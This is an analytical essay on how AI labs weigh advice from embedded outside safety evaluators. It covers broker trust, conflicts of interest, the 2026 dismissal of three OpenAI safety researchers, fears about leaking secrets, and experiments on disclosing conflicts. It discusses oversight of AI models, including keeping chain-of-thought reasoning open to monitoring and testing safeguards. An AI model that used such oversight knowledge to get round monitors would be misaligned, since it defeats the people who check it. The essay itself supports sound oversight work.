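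Fleming and Waguespack attribute this to trust. Engineers worried that commercial interests would take over their work or that factions would split it, so they were wary of people who linked groups that didn't know each other. Meeting a broker face to face could ease that worry. But Fleming and Waguespack infer this from career patterns, and attendance may have helped brokers in other ways, such as letting them hear about leadership posts.

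An embedded evaluator can at least meet the lab's staff in person, which may help to earn their trust. This seems to conflict with Hornsey's finding that foreign critics gained nothing from having lived in Australia for years. However, Hornsey's participants only read about a stranger, whereas the internet engineers could meet the broker and ask questions. Time spent inside a lab may help an evaluator with the engineers who talk to them, but do little to reassure an executive who only knows that the evaluator was there.

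The kind of boundary a person crosses also matters. Fleming and Waguespack's boundary spanners worked across technical areas of one community, as someone at a lab might work on both monitoring and interpretability, and that kind of range looks like expertise. A tie to another organisation raises doubts about whom the person serves, so an evaluator or liaison is likely to face some of the distrust that brokers faced.

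Brokers' behaviour can ease or worsen this suspicion. *The Strain of Spanning Structural Holes* (2023) distinguishes between bringing separate contacts together and keeping them apart. In email records from 1,536 university employees, a survey of 242 workers and an experiment with 273 more, keeping contacts apart was associated with more burnout and, through burnout, with more abusive behaviour toward colleagues. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests that brokers who introduce people to each other seem more benevolent.

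An evaluator who works with competing labs often can't introduce their monitoring teams to each other, even if both are struggling with the same problem, because confidentiality rules may forbid it. The evaluator then loses one of the better ways for a go-between to earn trust.

### Arrangements that make go-betweens trusted

Because both sides have reasons for doubt, brokerage tends to break down unless something supports it. *Stabilizing brokerage* (Golub, Stovel and Meyersson Milgrom, 2011) identifies three mechanisms that can support it, namely social isolation, broker capture and organisational grafting. Each relies on supporting institutions and has a rough counterpart in AI safety.

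A socially isolated go-between has few personal ties to either side and so little reason to favour one. An evaluator with no friends, former colleagues or job prospects at any lab would qualify, but AI safety is a small field, so there can't be many. Such an evaluator would also lack the informal contacts through which people learn what is going on.

A go-between is captured when one side gains a hold over them. A lab employee who acts as liaison to evaluators is close to this position, because the lab pays their salary and can fire them. This gives the lab a reason to trust the liaison and the evaluators a reason to be cautious.

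Grafting attaches the go-between's role to an organisation, so people who barely know the go-between can rely on the organisation's rules and backing. Golub and colleagues suggest this may be the most stable and effective solution, though it requires the most from institutions. OpenAI's November agreements partly do this by naming the assessors and setting terms for their contact with staff. But OpenAI said nobody had yet set standards for this work, so each agreement depends largely on what the lab and the evaluator negotiated.

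Tighter rules can also make a go-between less useful. *Free to Be Trusted*, a study of buyers and suppliers, argues that suppliers' representatives trust purchasing managers more when the managers' company leaves them free to interpret their role. A manager who needs permission for everything can't credibly promise much. If every answer from a lab's liaison has to pass through lawyers, the lab may worry less about the liaison's loyalty, but METR will have less reason to believe what the liaison tells it.

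### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three worked on safety, and outside contact was central to the work of at least two of them. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what led up to the dismissals.

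Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on models' chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces while it works on a problem. They argued that developers should preserve the ability to monitor this reasoning. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI and several of its rivals.

In the summer of 2026, staff at some AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to use these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a version without company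 secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

Korbak's contact with outsiders came through the Hugging Face investigation. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak says he worried that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team working with METR. METR contracted Greenblatt to help with the logs, and Korbak says the two communicated through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

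On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

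The researchers have publicly described the reasons they heard. The table draws on The Wall Street Journal's account, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and a report by Financial Express.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
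| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and hadn't acted on her request to remove it; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

In an open letter, the three denied being the source for The Information's article. They also said they had coordinated their outside contact with board members and senior executives, Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking confidential information to The Information. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

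OpenAI gives a different account. In a note on October 9, its research leaders wrote that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. The company told NPR that the researchers had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told The Wall Street Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said that it had no problem with Wang's email access in itself, which seems to conflict with the reason she says she was given.

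OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or what the further breach was. The researchers say they never got a written explanation either, so they can't rebut the charge in detail. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. It may also be unable to describe a leak of technical secrets without revealing some of them. If the deleted messages can't be recovered, even a full investigation might not establish what the researchers told Greenblatt.

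The sequence of events fits more than one explanation. The leaked story concerned the kind of design the researchers had been arguing against. This would make them convenient targets if OpenAI wanted to silence critics, but also obvious suspects to an honest investigator, since they had a motive to alert the public. In a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni partly hoped for a third explanation, a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

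The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from its work with METR, but the following month OpenAI signed an agreement with METR and three other groups. The agreement doesn't explain the dismissals, because a company could want outside assessors and still punish employees who talk to them too freely.

### What the dismissals reveal about outside contact

The case does show that contact with evaluators can put an insider's job at risk, even when that contact is part of the job. OpenAI's explanation that Signal wasn't the sole reason implies that how staff communicated with outsiders counted against them. Consulting management may not be enough protection. In the letter, the researchers wrote that Balesni had checked in with his managers throughout, which is roughly what the IMD article recommends. If that's accurate, it didn't protect him, although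 he was investigated by security staff and not by a supervisor who felt left out.

The size of the risk is much harder to estimate, because a few disputed cases can't establish a rate. OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety groups, but it hasn't published how many do or what happened to them. The Free Press Journal mentions one earlier case, from April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

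The dismissals may make other employees cautious. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties, and Wang worried that staff wouldn't tell auditors what was really going on. Both are parties to the dispute, but whichever side is right, an engineer who reads about the dismissals has a reason to say less to an evaluator, because neither side has made clear where the limits were.

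None of this measures the weight OpenAI gave to anyone's advice. OpenAI kept no public record of its first position on Balesni's proposal or of how much that position changed. A company could keep or dismiss a researcher whether or not it adopted their idea.

In the letter, the researchers urged OpenAI to honour its promise to embed outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and support open dialogue with outside safety researchers. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed. Because it had already made public commitments on auditors and monitoring, its stated position differed little, if at all, from the advice, so the weight it gave the advice cannot be calculated. thezvi similarly argues that OpenAI would have expressed strong support for these proposals whether or not it meant it.

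The dismissals might still affect how much outside advice safety teams use. Some of an evaluator's best recommendations start when an employee mentions that a log is incomplete or that a test was easier than it looks. If employees stop mentioning such things, the evaluator's advice gets worse, and a safety team may then be right to give it less weight.

### The fear of carrying secrets to a rival

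Labs worry about what evaluators will take with them, as well as what their own staff disclose. Reuters reported in October 2026, citing people familiar with the discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded staff could take proprietary information to competitors. The companies were also negotiating over what evaluators could publish, but limits on publication would not stop someone from passing secrets to a rival privately.

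The fear has some basis, because an evaluator who learns how one lab made its model reason more efficiently will still know it when working with the next lab. The evaluator might accidentally reveal some of it, for example by asking an unusually specific question. An engineer who worries about such leaks may withhold information even without doubting the evaluator's skill or honesty about safety.

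In the earlier benchmark, t² stood for doubt about whether an adviser's ties bias the advice. Fear of leaks instead mostly reduces what the adviser gets to see, which raises a², the variance of the adviser's own errors. Suppose the team's errors have a variance of 4 and a well-informed evaluator's have a variance of 2, so the best weight is 0.67. If the lab withholds enough information to raise the evaluator's variance to 6, the best weight falls to 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.40, the same as when doubts about bias had a variance of 4. But the lab can't fix this problem by becoming more confident in the evaluator's motives. It has to share more information or accept worse advice.

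Anthropic's agreement to give METR staff "employee-like access" already involves this trade-off. According to The Wall Street Journal, Anthropic told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. Architecture can affect how much of a model's reasoning appears in writing, and so how far a monitor that reads it can be trusted. As one of Reuters' sources said, the secrets that labs most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

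One of two proposed safeguards that Reuters described would have lab employees observe embedded teams as they worked. An observer could stop an evaluator from opening a file outside the agreed limits, or clear an evaluator of a false accusation. Korbak might have been better off if a colleague had sat in on his conversations with Greenblatt. But an employee who wants to tell an evaluator that a manager is hiding test results won't do so in front of someone from the company.

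The other proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the chance of a secret leaking while it was still new. It wouldn't stop someone from moving to a rival lab a month later, so a lab worried about long-lasting secrets would also want a waiting period.

The effect of such a bar depends on whether it covers people or whole organisations. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the bar covered only people, METR could send a different team to each lab, though it would have to stop the teams from sharing what they learn. If it covered organisations, METR would have to choose between the labs, and few evaluators have enough expertise to replace it.

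Either version would limit what an outside adviser can contribute as a broker. Someone who has seen the same monitoring failure at two labs can tell the second lab that the failure isn't a fluke, and perhaps how to fix it. A lab may reasonably decide to give up this help rather than risk exposing its designs. It could keep more of the help by letting evaluators share general descriptions of safety failures, without details of the model, and by agreeing in advance who checks those descriptions.

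Clearer rules for employees would help too. In their letter, the dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, so that nobody would have to guess. A shared channel that both organisations can see and archive would suit routine questions. This fits a finding by Yoon and colleagues that teams whose communication tools made members' activity more visible trusted one another's knowledge more and coordinated better. If Korbak and Greenblatt had used only such a channel, OpenAI could have checked what they said without asking for anyone's phone. Staff would still need a confidential way to contact evaluators about the lab itself, and the lab would have to promise in writing not to treat using it as a breach of trust.

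## Independence and conflicts of interest

OpenAI could dismiss Tomek Korbak, but not Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, the METR researchers he was helping. At most, it could stop inviting them back. This is the usual reason for expecting an outsider's advice to be more honest than an insider's, and so for giving it more weight.

An adviser is independent if they have no ties that would make them gain or lose by reaching a particular conclusion. A conflict of interest is a tie that gives an adviser a reason to bias their judgement, whether or not they do so. Both depend on the question as well as the person. Someone who owns shares in Anthropic has a conflict when advising it on whether to delay a release, but hardly any when advising it on which of two equally expensive monitors works better.

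An adviser can have independence or competence without the other, though people sometimes treat independence as a kind of competence. The American telecommunications agency NTIA, in *Independent Evaluations*, described companies' internal evaluations as more mature and robust than independent ones, but warned that companies might be more forgiving of themselves than an outsider would be. Kalkar and colleagues explain that, under a law California's legislature passed in September 2026, an organisation that wants the state to designate it as a verifier of AI systems must demonstrate expertise as well as independence. The industry body Frontier Model Forum (2025) also lists independence and expertise as separate benefits of outside assessment. The two can be hard to combine, since many of the people who know most about advanced models have worked for the companies that build them.

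Independence also differs from neutrality, which means having no prior leaning on the question. A researcher who has argued for ten years that AI could cause a catastrophe isn't neutral, but they are still independent if nobody could penalize them for changing their mind. Independence doesn't require distance either. An evaluator who has a desk in the lab but is paid by someone else is more independent than a testing firm on another continent that gets most of its income from the lab.

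### Where conflicts come from

| Source of the conflict | What the adviser could gain or lose | Likely effect on findings about the host |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by the host | The next contract | Softer |
| Other business with the host | Sales, consulting fees or joint projects | Softer |
| Hope of a job or continued access | An offer, an invitation or free use of models | Softer |
| A stake in a rival | Shares, or a future job there | Harsher |
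| Shared funders or convictions | Donations, or standing among like-minded people | Softer or harsher |

An evaluator on a fixed fee earns the same whatever it finds, so most of the pressure comes from the hope of being hired again. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and does other assessments without payment. It refuses any funding that depends on the results. A company that pays only costs has less leverage over an evaluator, though an organisation that has hired staff for the work may still fear losing it.

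An assessor's other business with a client can matter more than the fee for the assessment. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and slightly more for consulting and other services, so Andersen risked losing both if it upset Enron's executives.

The hope of a job can influence an adviser before anyone makes an offer. Charnock and colleagues note that certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. For a small company, the equivalent of a job offer is a takeover offer. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more useful on its own. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's motives,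 but the sum also shows how much the owners of an evaluation company could gain from staying on good terms with a lab.

Shared funders and beliefs are harder to assess. AFP reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* that critics, among them the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubt that METR is independent, since it has links to people who work for Anthropic or invest in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives give it any money. Both could be right, since METR could have funders who invest in Anthropic and friends who work there without taking money from the company or its executives.

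Such ties could make METR gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI. METR has publicly criticised the reasoning in several of Anthropic's risk reports, which is some evidence against this, but nobody knows what it would have written without the ties. A shared conviction that AI is dangerous could instead make an evaluator too severe with every lab. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "ideological capture" as well as capture by industry. Excluding everyone with strong views would be difficult, because people often take this kind of job out of concern about AI risk.

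### What a conflict does to good and bad news

If a lab neither employs nor pays an adviser, it has fewer ways to punish unwelcome findings, and the adviser has less reason to soften them. This independence should add weight to the adviser's reassuring findings, but much less to alarming ones.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a monitoring system has a serious flaw. Two equally skilled evaluators each have an 80% chance of noticing the flaw if it exists and a 5% chance of wrongly thinking they have found one if it doesn't. One reports every flaw they think they have found, while the other fears losing the next contract and reports only half.

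| Evaluator | Chance of a flaw after a warning | Chance of a flaw after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| Reports everything | 80% | 5% |
| Keeps quiet half the time | 80% | 13% |

A warning from the timid evaluator is as informative as the other evaluator's, because they suppress true and false alarms at the same rate. If they mainly suppress doubtful alarms, their warnings are more reliable than the other evaluator's. But the risk remaining after their all-clear is more than twice as high. A safety team should therefore take a paid consultant's warning as seriously as an independent evaluator's, and give the consultant's all-clear less weight.

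The earlier benchmark for the weight of advice didn't account for this, because it treated the adviser's bias as equally likely to go either way. When a team knows which conclusion would benefit an adviser, the right weight depends on what the adviser concludes. For an adviser with a stake in a rival, the pattern reverses, and praise would be more informative than criticism.

There is some evidence that people find a message less persuasive when they can attribute it to the speaker's or audience's opinions. In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) gave participants a speech by a politician attacking a company for polluting a river. The speech was more persuasive when participants believed that the politician had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters than when they believed that the politician was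 an environmentalist addressing other environmentalists.

Eagly and colleagues distinguished two biases that listeners might suspect in a speaker. Knowledge bias is a distorted view of the facts that comes from the speaker's background, and reporting bias is an unwillingness to say what they really think. An outside employer mostly helps with reporting bias. A METR researcher may feel free to speak and still overestimate a danger because everyone at work worries about it. An Accenture consultant might see the danger accurately but hesitate to mention it.

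The experiment concerned a political speech, and the participants weren't specialists defending their own work, so the size of the effect probably wouldn't carry over to a lab. But the pattern suggests that advisers may be most persuasive when they say something people don't expect from them. An evaluator known for worrying about AI could do more than a consultant to convince a safety team that a risk is small. If Accenture asked Anthropic to postpone a profitable release, engineers would have trouble dismissing the request as Accenture's usual advice.

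### Dependence on access

Ryan Greenblatt argued for something close to embedded assessment in 2024, when he was a contractor at Anthropic with access to its internal models. He thought labs should give employee-level access to researchers who work for other organisations. Some safety research needs access that labs don't offer to the public, and a researcher who takes a job at a lab to get it acquires a conflict of interest. The lab can also control how the research is communicated. Greenblatt thought an outside employer would largely solve both problems. He considered this especially important for people working on labs' safety policies, since they might later become outside evaluators.

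Another participant in the online discussion replied that most of the conflict would remain, because a small organisation that depends on a large lab for access has a reason to criticise the lab less. A researcher who had been given access once would probably want it again. Greenblatt accepted that this was a problem for any research that needs a lab's models, but he still thought that having no job at the lab and no shares in it made a substantial difference. The two agreed that their disagreement was mostly a difference of intuition.

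How much the objection matters depends on what the adviser would lose by falling out with the lab. An employee can lose a salary, shares, colleagues and access to the models. A researcher employed elsewhere loses only the access, and can move to a different project. But access is nearly as important as money to an organisation that exists to examine advanced models. Only a few companies build such models, so losing access to one company's models could seriously harm the organisation.

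Evaluators do have some power. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have publicly promised to host them, so a lab that dropped METR just after a harsh report would face awkward questions. But the lab could easily blame scheduling or security, and the evaluator might never learn the real reason. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power as lopsided. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the company Humane Intelligence and is one of Kalkar's co-authors, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access.

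### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation is the best test of the objection so far because money played such a small part in it. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models to analyse more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The credits paid for the work and didn't add to anyone's salary. Without them, though, METR or its donors would have had to find the money or settle for a smaller study, so the evaluators still relied on OpenAI's generosity even though it didn't pay them.

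Wijk and colleagues acknowledged the other kind of dependence in a footnote, writing that METR's work relies on good relations with companies. They knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This concern affected judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

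The admission confirms that concern about future invitations can shape a report even when the host pays nothing. But the concern was also partly for the public. If a harsh report led every lab to investigate its incidents in private, the public would learn less, and METR might reasonably choose gentler wording to avoid that. An engineer at OpenAI can't tell how much of the restraint came from this and how much from METR wanting to be invited back. Either way, the reader of a carefully worded criticism should suspect that the private version was blunter.

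The investigation itself was more encouraging. OpenAI originally planned to host the researchers for two days. After they questioned in their first report how OpenAI had put the data together, it invited them back for two more days. After they pointed out in their second report that the data was incomplete, it invited them again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. Criticism led to more access in this case, but a request for more data is fairly comfortable for a host to hear. OpenAI might have responded differently to a finding that managers had been negligent.

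OpenAI also decided what the investigation would cover. It set the range of dates and excluded its own investigation and its plans for preventing another incident. The researchers were free to reach their own conclusions on seven agreed questions, but they couldn't use the visit to examine whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, one of the subjects its safety team might most have needed advice on.

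An evaluator risks less by displeasing a lab if the contract already guarantees the next visit. Charnock and colleagues point out that a lab that arranges reviews one at a time may prefer to commission them when it expects good results, and they recommend continuous assessment instead. In other industries, the law can provide the guarantee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and they return the next day even if they have annoyed the operator.

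Evaluators who are permanently embedded in a lab risk growing fond of the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, or having colleagues who aren't embedded review the findings. But rotation would also remove evaluators just as they had learned how the systems work and the engineers had learned to trust them. Outside review avoids this problem, so it seems the better choice where the main concern is whether the safety team will listen.

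### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation and also does other business with it, two of the conflicts that METR avoids. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. When Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on September 18, 2026, both companies said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

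According to AFP, Anthropic justified paying for the work by citing its importance and urgency, and said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also cites Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI in practice as a reason for choosing the firm. This argument for Accenture's competence may well be correct, but it doesn't address doubts about its independence, and the commercial work that gives Accenture this knowledge also gives it a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

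Accenture's size helps a little, because with revenue of about $70 billion a year, it could survive losing Anthropic as a client more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing access to the main labs. The agreement is also non-exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers, as ITPro reported in *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. But someone in Accenture's Faculty business writes the memo, and that person's prospects may depend heavily on whether the Anthropic contract goes well.

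On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter from evaluators asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The number of signatories later passed 200. AFP quotes three minimum conditions for an evaluation organisation:

- No frontier AI company should own or govern it.
- It should have no other significant commercial business with such companies.
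- It should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

These conditions allow a lab to pay for an evaluation, provided the fee doesn't depend on the results. Nobody has suggested that Accenture's fee does, so its difficulty is the joint business group. Whether the group breaches the second condition depends on what counts as "significant". The partnership could be a small part of Accenture's revenue and still matter a great deal to the executives who run it.

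METR's investigation at OpenAI appears to meet all three conditions, although its researchers said they had worried about future invitations. The letter also calls for protection from retaliation, according to Reuters. That could help if "retaliation" includes quietly not inviting an evaluator back. A lab could easily get around such a rule unless it had also committed in advance to a schedule of visits.

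Some people would prefer that labs not choose which evaluators get paid. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that the leading AI companies would pay into, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC for *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model. A shared fund could provide one, and no single lab could cut off an evaluator's income after a bad report. But the companies as a group might still prefer lenient evaluators, so somebody else should decide who gets the money. Each lab would also still control access to its own models.

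Anthropic's safety team can repeat any attack that Faculty's staff demonstrate, so the payment matters less often than the public argument suggests. It matters mainly when Faculty's staff test a safeguard for a month and conclude that it is sound, because the team then has to ask how hard they tried. METR's access problem raises the same question, but Accenture's commercial ties make it more pressing.

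### Two older disputes

Researchers were arguing about outside ties well before anyone embedded an evaluator in an AI lab. In 2018, Facebook was recruiting professors who would keep their university posts while spending much of their time at the company. Benjamin Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros objected in the essay *You Cannot Serve Two Masters*, arguing that a professor with two employers has divided obligations and that society needs academics who can study and criticise the technology industry without working for it.

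Defenders of dual posts included Yann LeCun, who held one at Facebook and New York University. They argued that the arrangement gives academics access to industry's computing power and practical problems while they continue to teach. A university that forbids it may lose the professor to a company.

The defenders' case is about competence, while the critics' is mostly about independence. A professor who spends three days a week at a lab probably gives its safety team better advice than one who never visits, but is less useful to a journalist or legislator who wants an outside opinion of the lab. How much the university salary protects the professor's independence depends on how it compares with what the lab pays, and on whether the professor's research could continue without the lab's computers.

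An adviser's independence can count for little if staff reject the adviser on other grounds. On March 26, 2019, Google announced an eight-person external council to advise it on AI ethics. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for her removal, mainly because of her opposition to transgender rights and her views on immigration. Google dissolved the council on April 4.

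James didn't work for Google, and her career didn't depend on it. By the definition used here, she was more independent of the company than most of the people who signed the petition. The employees objected to her because they thought her values were wrong. It is hard to say how much of this was about her affiliation, because her own public views matched her employer's.

The council never gave advice, so the episode can't show how much weight anyone would have given it. Still, it suggests that when staff say they want independent advisers, they may partly mean advisers who are independent of management and share the staff's values. Many people on a lab's safety team would probably see METR that way, though a product team that thinks the danger is exaggerated might be less likely to.

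### Who needs the adviser to be independent

An adviser's independence matters most to people who can't check the advice. The public can't rerun the tests or question the engineers, so they have to judge the source. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, in which 56% of Americans said they would entrust "independent subject matter experts" with developing AI guardrails. Because that phrase combines independence with expertise, we can't tell which of them respondents cared about.

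A lab's leaders can order more tests, but they rely on others to interpret the results, and those people often have a stake in the outcome. The product team wants to ship, while the safety team may have a reputation for wanting more time. An outsider who gains nothing from either result can be more useful to a chief executive than a slightly better-informed insider.

When a lab's safety team is judging advice for its own use, it needs the researcher to be independent less than other audiences do, because it can check much of the technical advice itself and may already agree with the rest. For example, OpenAI researchers who read Goodfire's findings will care mainly about whether Goodfire's methods work.

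A safety team may need an independent adviser to convince somebody else. Suppose the head of monitoring has been asking for months to extend the monitor to every internal use of AI agents, and executives have refused because of the cost. An evaluator then recommends the same thing. The team already agreed, so the weight-of-advice formula gives no result, but the executives might give way. The evaluator's influence comes from being outside the team, and it would be smaller if the team were paying the evaluator or had drafted the recommendation.

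A safety team may be tempted to choose advisers who already agree with it. Suppose an outside researcher would support a delay 80% of the time when one is needed and 20% of the time when it isn't. If executives initially think there is a 20% chance that a delay is needed, support from a researcher they picked themselves should raise their estimate to 50%. But if the safety team quietly consulted up to three such researchers and presented the first who agreed, it would find a supporter about 99% of the time when a delay was needed and 49% of the time when it wasn't. The executives should then raise their estimate only to about 34%.

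If a safety team consults only researchers who it expects will oppose a release, their advice is weaker evidence, even if none of them has a conflict of interest. The same is true when managers invite only evaluators who they expect will approve the release. A lab that wants its leaders to take outside advice seriously could have the board choose the evaluator before anyone knows the evaluator's view, and ask for a written opinion before the evaluator discusses the question with the safety team or the managers.

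## What happens when ties are disclosed

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to declare it. Nobody has to give up a job, a contract or a friendship, but the people who receive the advice have to decide how far to discount it, and they often don't know how. In experiments, disclosure has made people trust an adviser less, more or about the same, and it has sometimes led them to follow advice more often while trusting it less.

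An AI evaluator can disclose its ties, such as who pays it and which companies its staff have worked for. It can also disclose its findings and the terms of an engagement, including what the lab let it see and whether the lab could change the report. An evaluator may disclose some of these without the others. For example, it could truthfully declare that it took no money from a lab but leave out that the lab approved every word of the report.

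The audience matters too, because a lab's safety team and the public start out knowing different things.

| What there is to disclose | What the safety team typically knows | What the public typically knows |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | The adviser's employer, but perhaps not their shares or job applications | Whatever the evaluator declares or journalists find out |
| Terms of the engagement | Managers and lawyers negotiated them; engineers may know only some | Whatever either side publishes |
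| Findings | A full private version | The version left after redaction |

Most experiments test what happens when the person receiving advice learns about a tie, so they are more relevant to the safety team. The public arguments of autumn 2026 were mostly about terms and findings.

### Why the effect can go either way

In the benchmark model, disclosure changes the weight an adviser deserves by changing t², the team's uncertainty about the adviser's bias. Suppose the team's own errors have variance s² = 4 and the adviser's have variance a² = 2.

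| What the team believed beforehand | t² before | t² after | Best weight before | Best weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected a serious bias | 4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Suspected nothing | 0 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Already knew about the tie | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The team might have heard that an evaluator was close to a rival lab. She explains that she worked there for three months and owns no shares. This is less than the team had feared, so the weight of her advice rises to 4 / (4 + 2 + 1) = 0.57. The team might also have thought a consultant had no stake in the outcome, then learned that his firm sells services to the lab's product division. The weight of his advice then falls to 4 / (4 + 2 + 4) = 0.40.

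The third case may be common in AI safety, where many people already know who used to work where. Disclosing a tie they already know about shouldn't change how much weight they give the advice.

Disclosure can help the team even when it lowers the weight given to a researcher's advice. If the consultant may really be biased, the team's estimate improves when it relies on him less. The evaluator's disclosure also improves the estimate, reducing its variance from 1.92 to 1.71, because the team had been giving the evaluator's good advice too little weight.

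In the model, the adviser gives the same advice after disclosing a tie, and the team follows that advice only to the extent that it believes what the advice says. Experiments have cast doubt on both assumptions.

### Advisers who exaggerate after disclosing

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make the advice itself worse. Their main experiment, which Cain describes in a dissertation, involved 147 students, as advisers or estimators, and six jars of coins, each worth between $10 and $28. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew the approximate range of values. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer their estimates were to its true value.

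Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and in one version a note under their advice disclosed this to the estimator.

| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
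| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration in the advice, which rose by $4. Estimators discounted the advice more, by $7.64 instead of $5.17, although that difference could be due to chance. The extra discount was too small to offset the rise, and estimators' earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round, a drop of borderline statistical significance.

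Disclosing a conflict may make advisers' advice more biased. One possible reason is moral licensing, in which advisers feel that misleading a listener is fair once they have given a warning. Another is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers expect listeners to discount their advice and exaggerate it to compensate. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that participants thought misleading someone was less unethical after a conflict had been disclosed. The evidence for strategic exaggeration was more mixed, since a smaller group of advisers toned down their advice for fear of losing credibility.

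People tended to undervalue the coin jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average answer of $18.14 almost matched the jars' true average of $18.16, and estimators did worse only because their individual answers were more scattered. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran another experiment with 261 people, using Pittsburgh house prices. Estimators had much better information, and each kept the same adviser for four rounds. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, estimators again earned less when the adviser disclosed a conflict.

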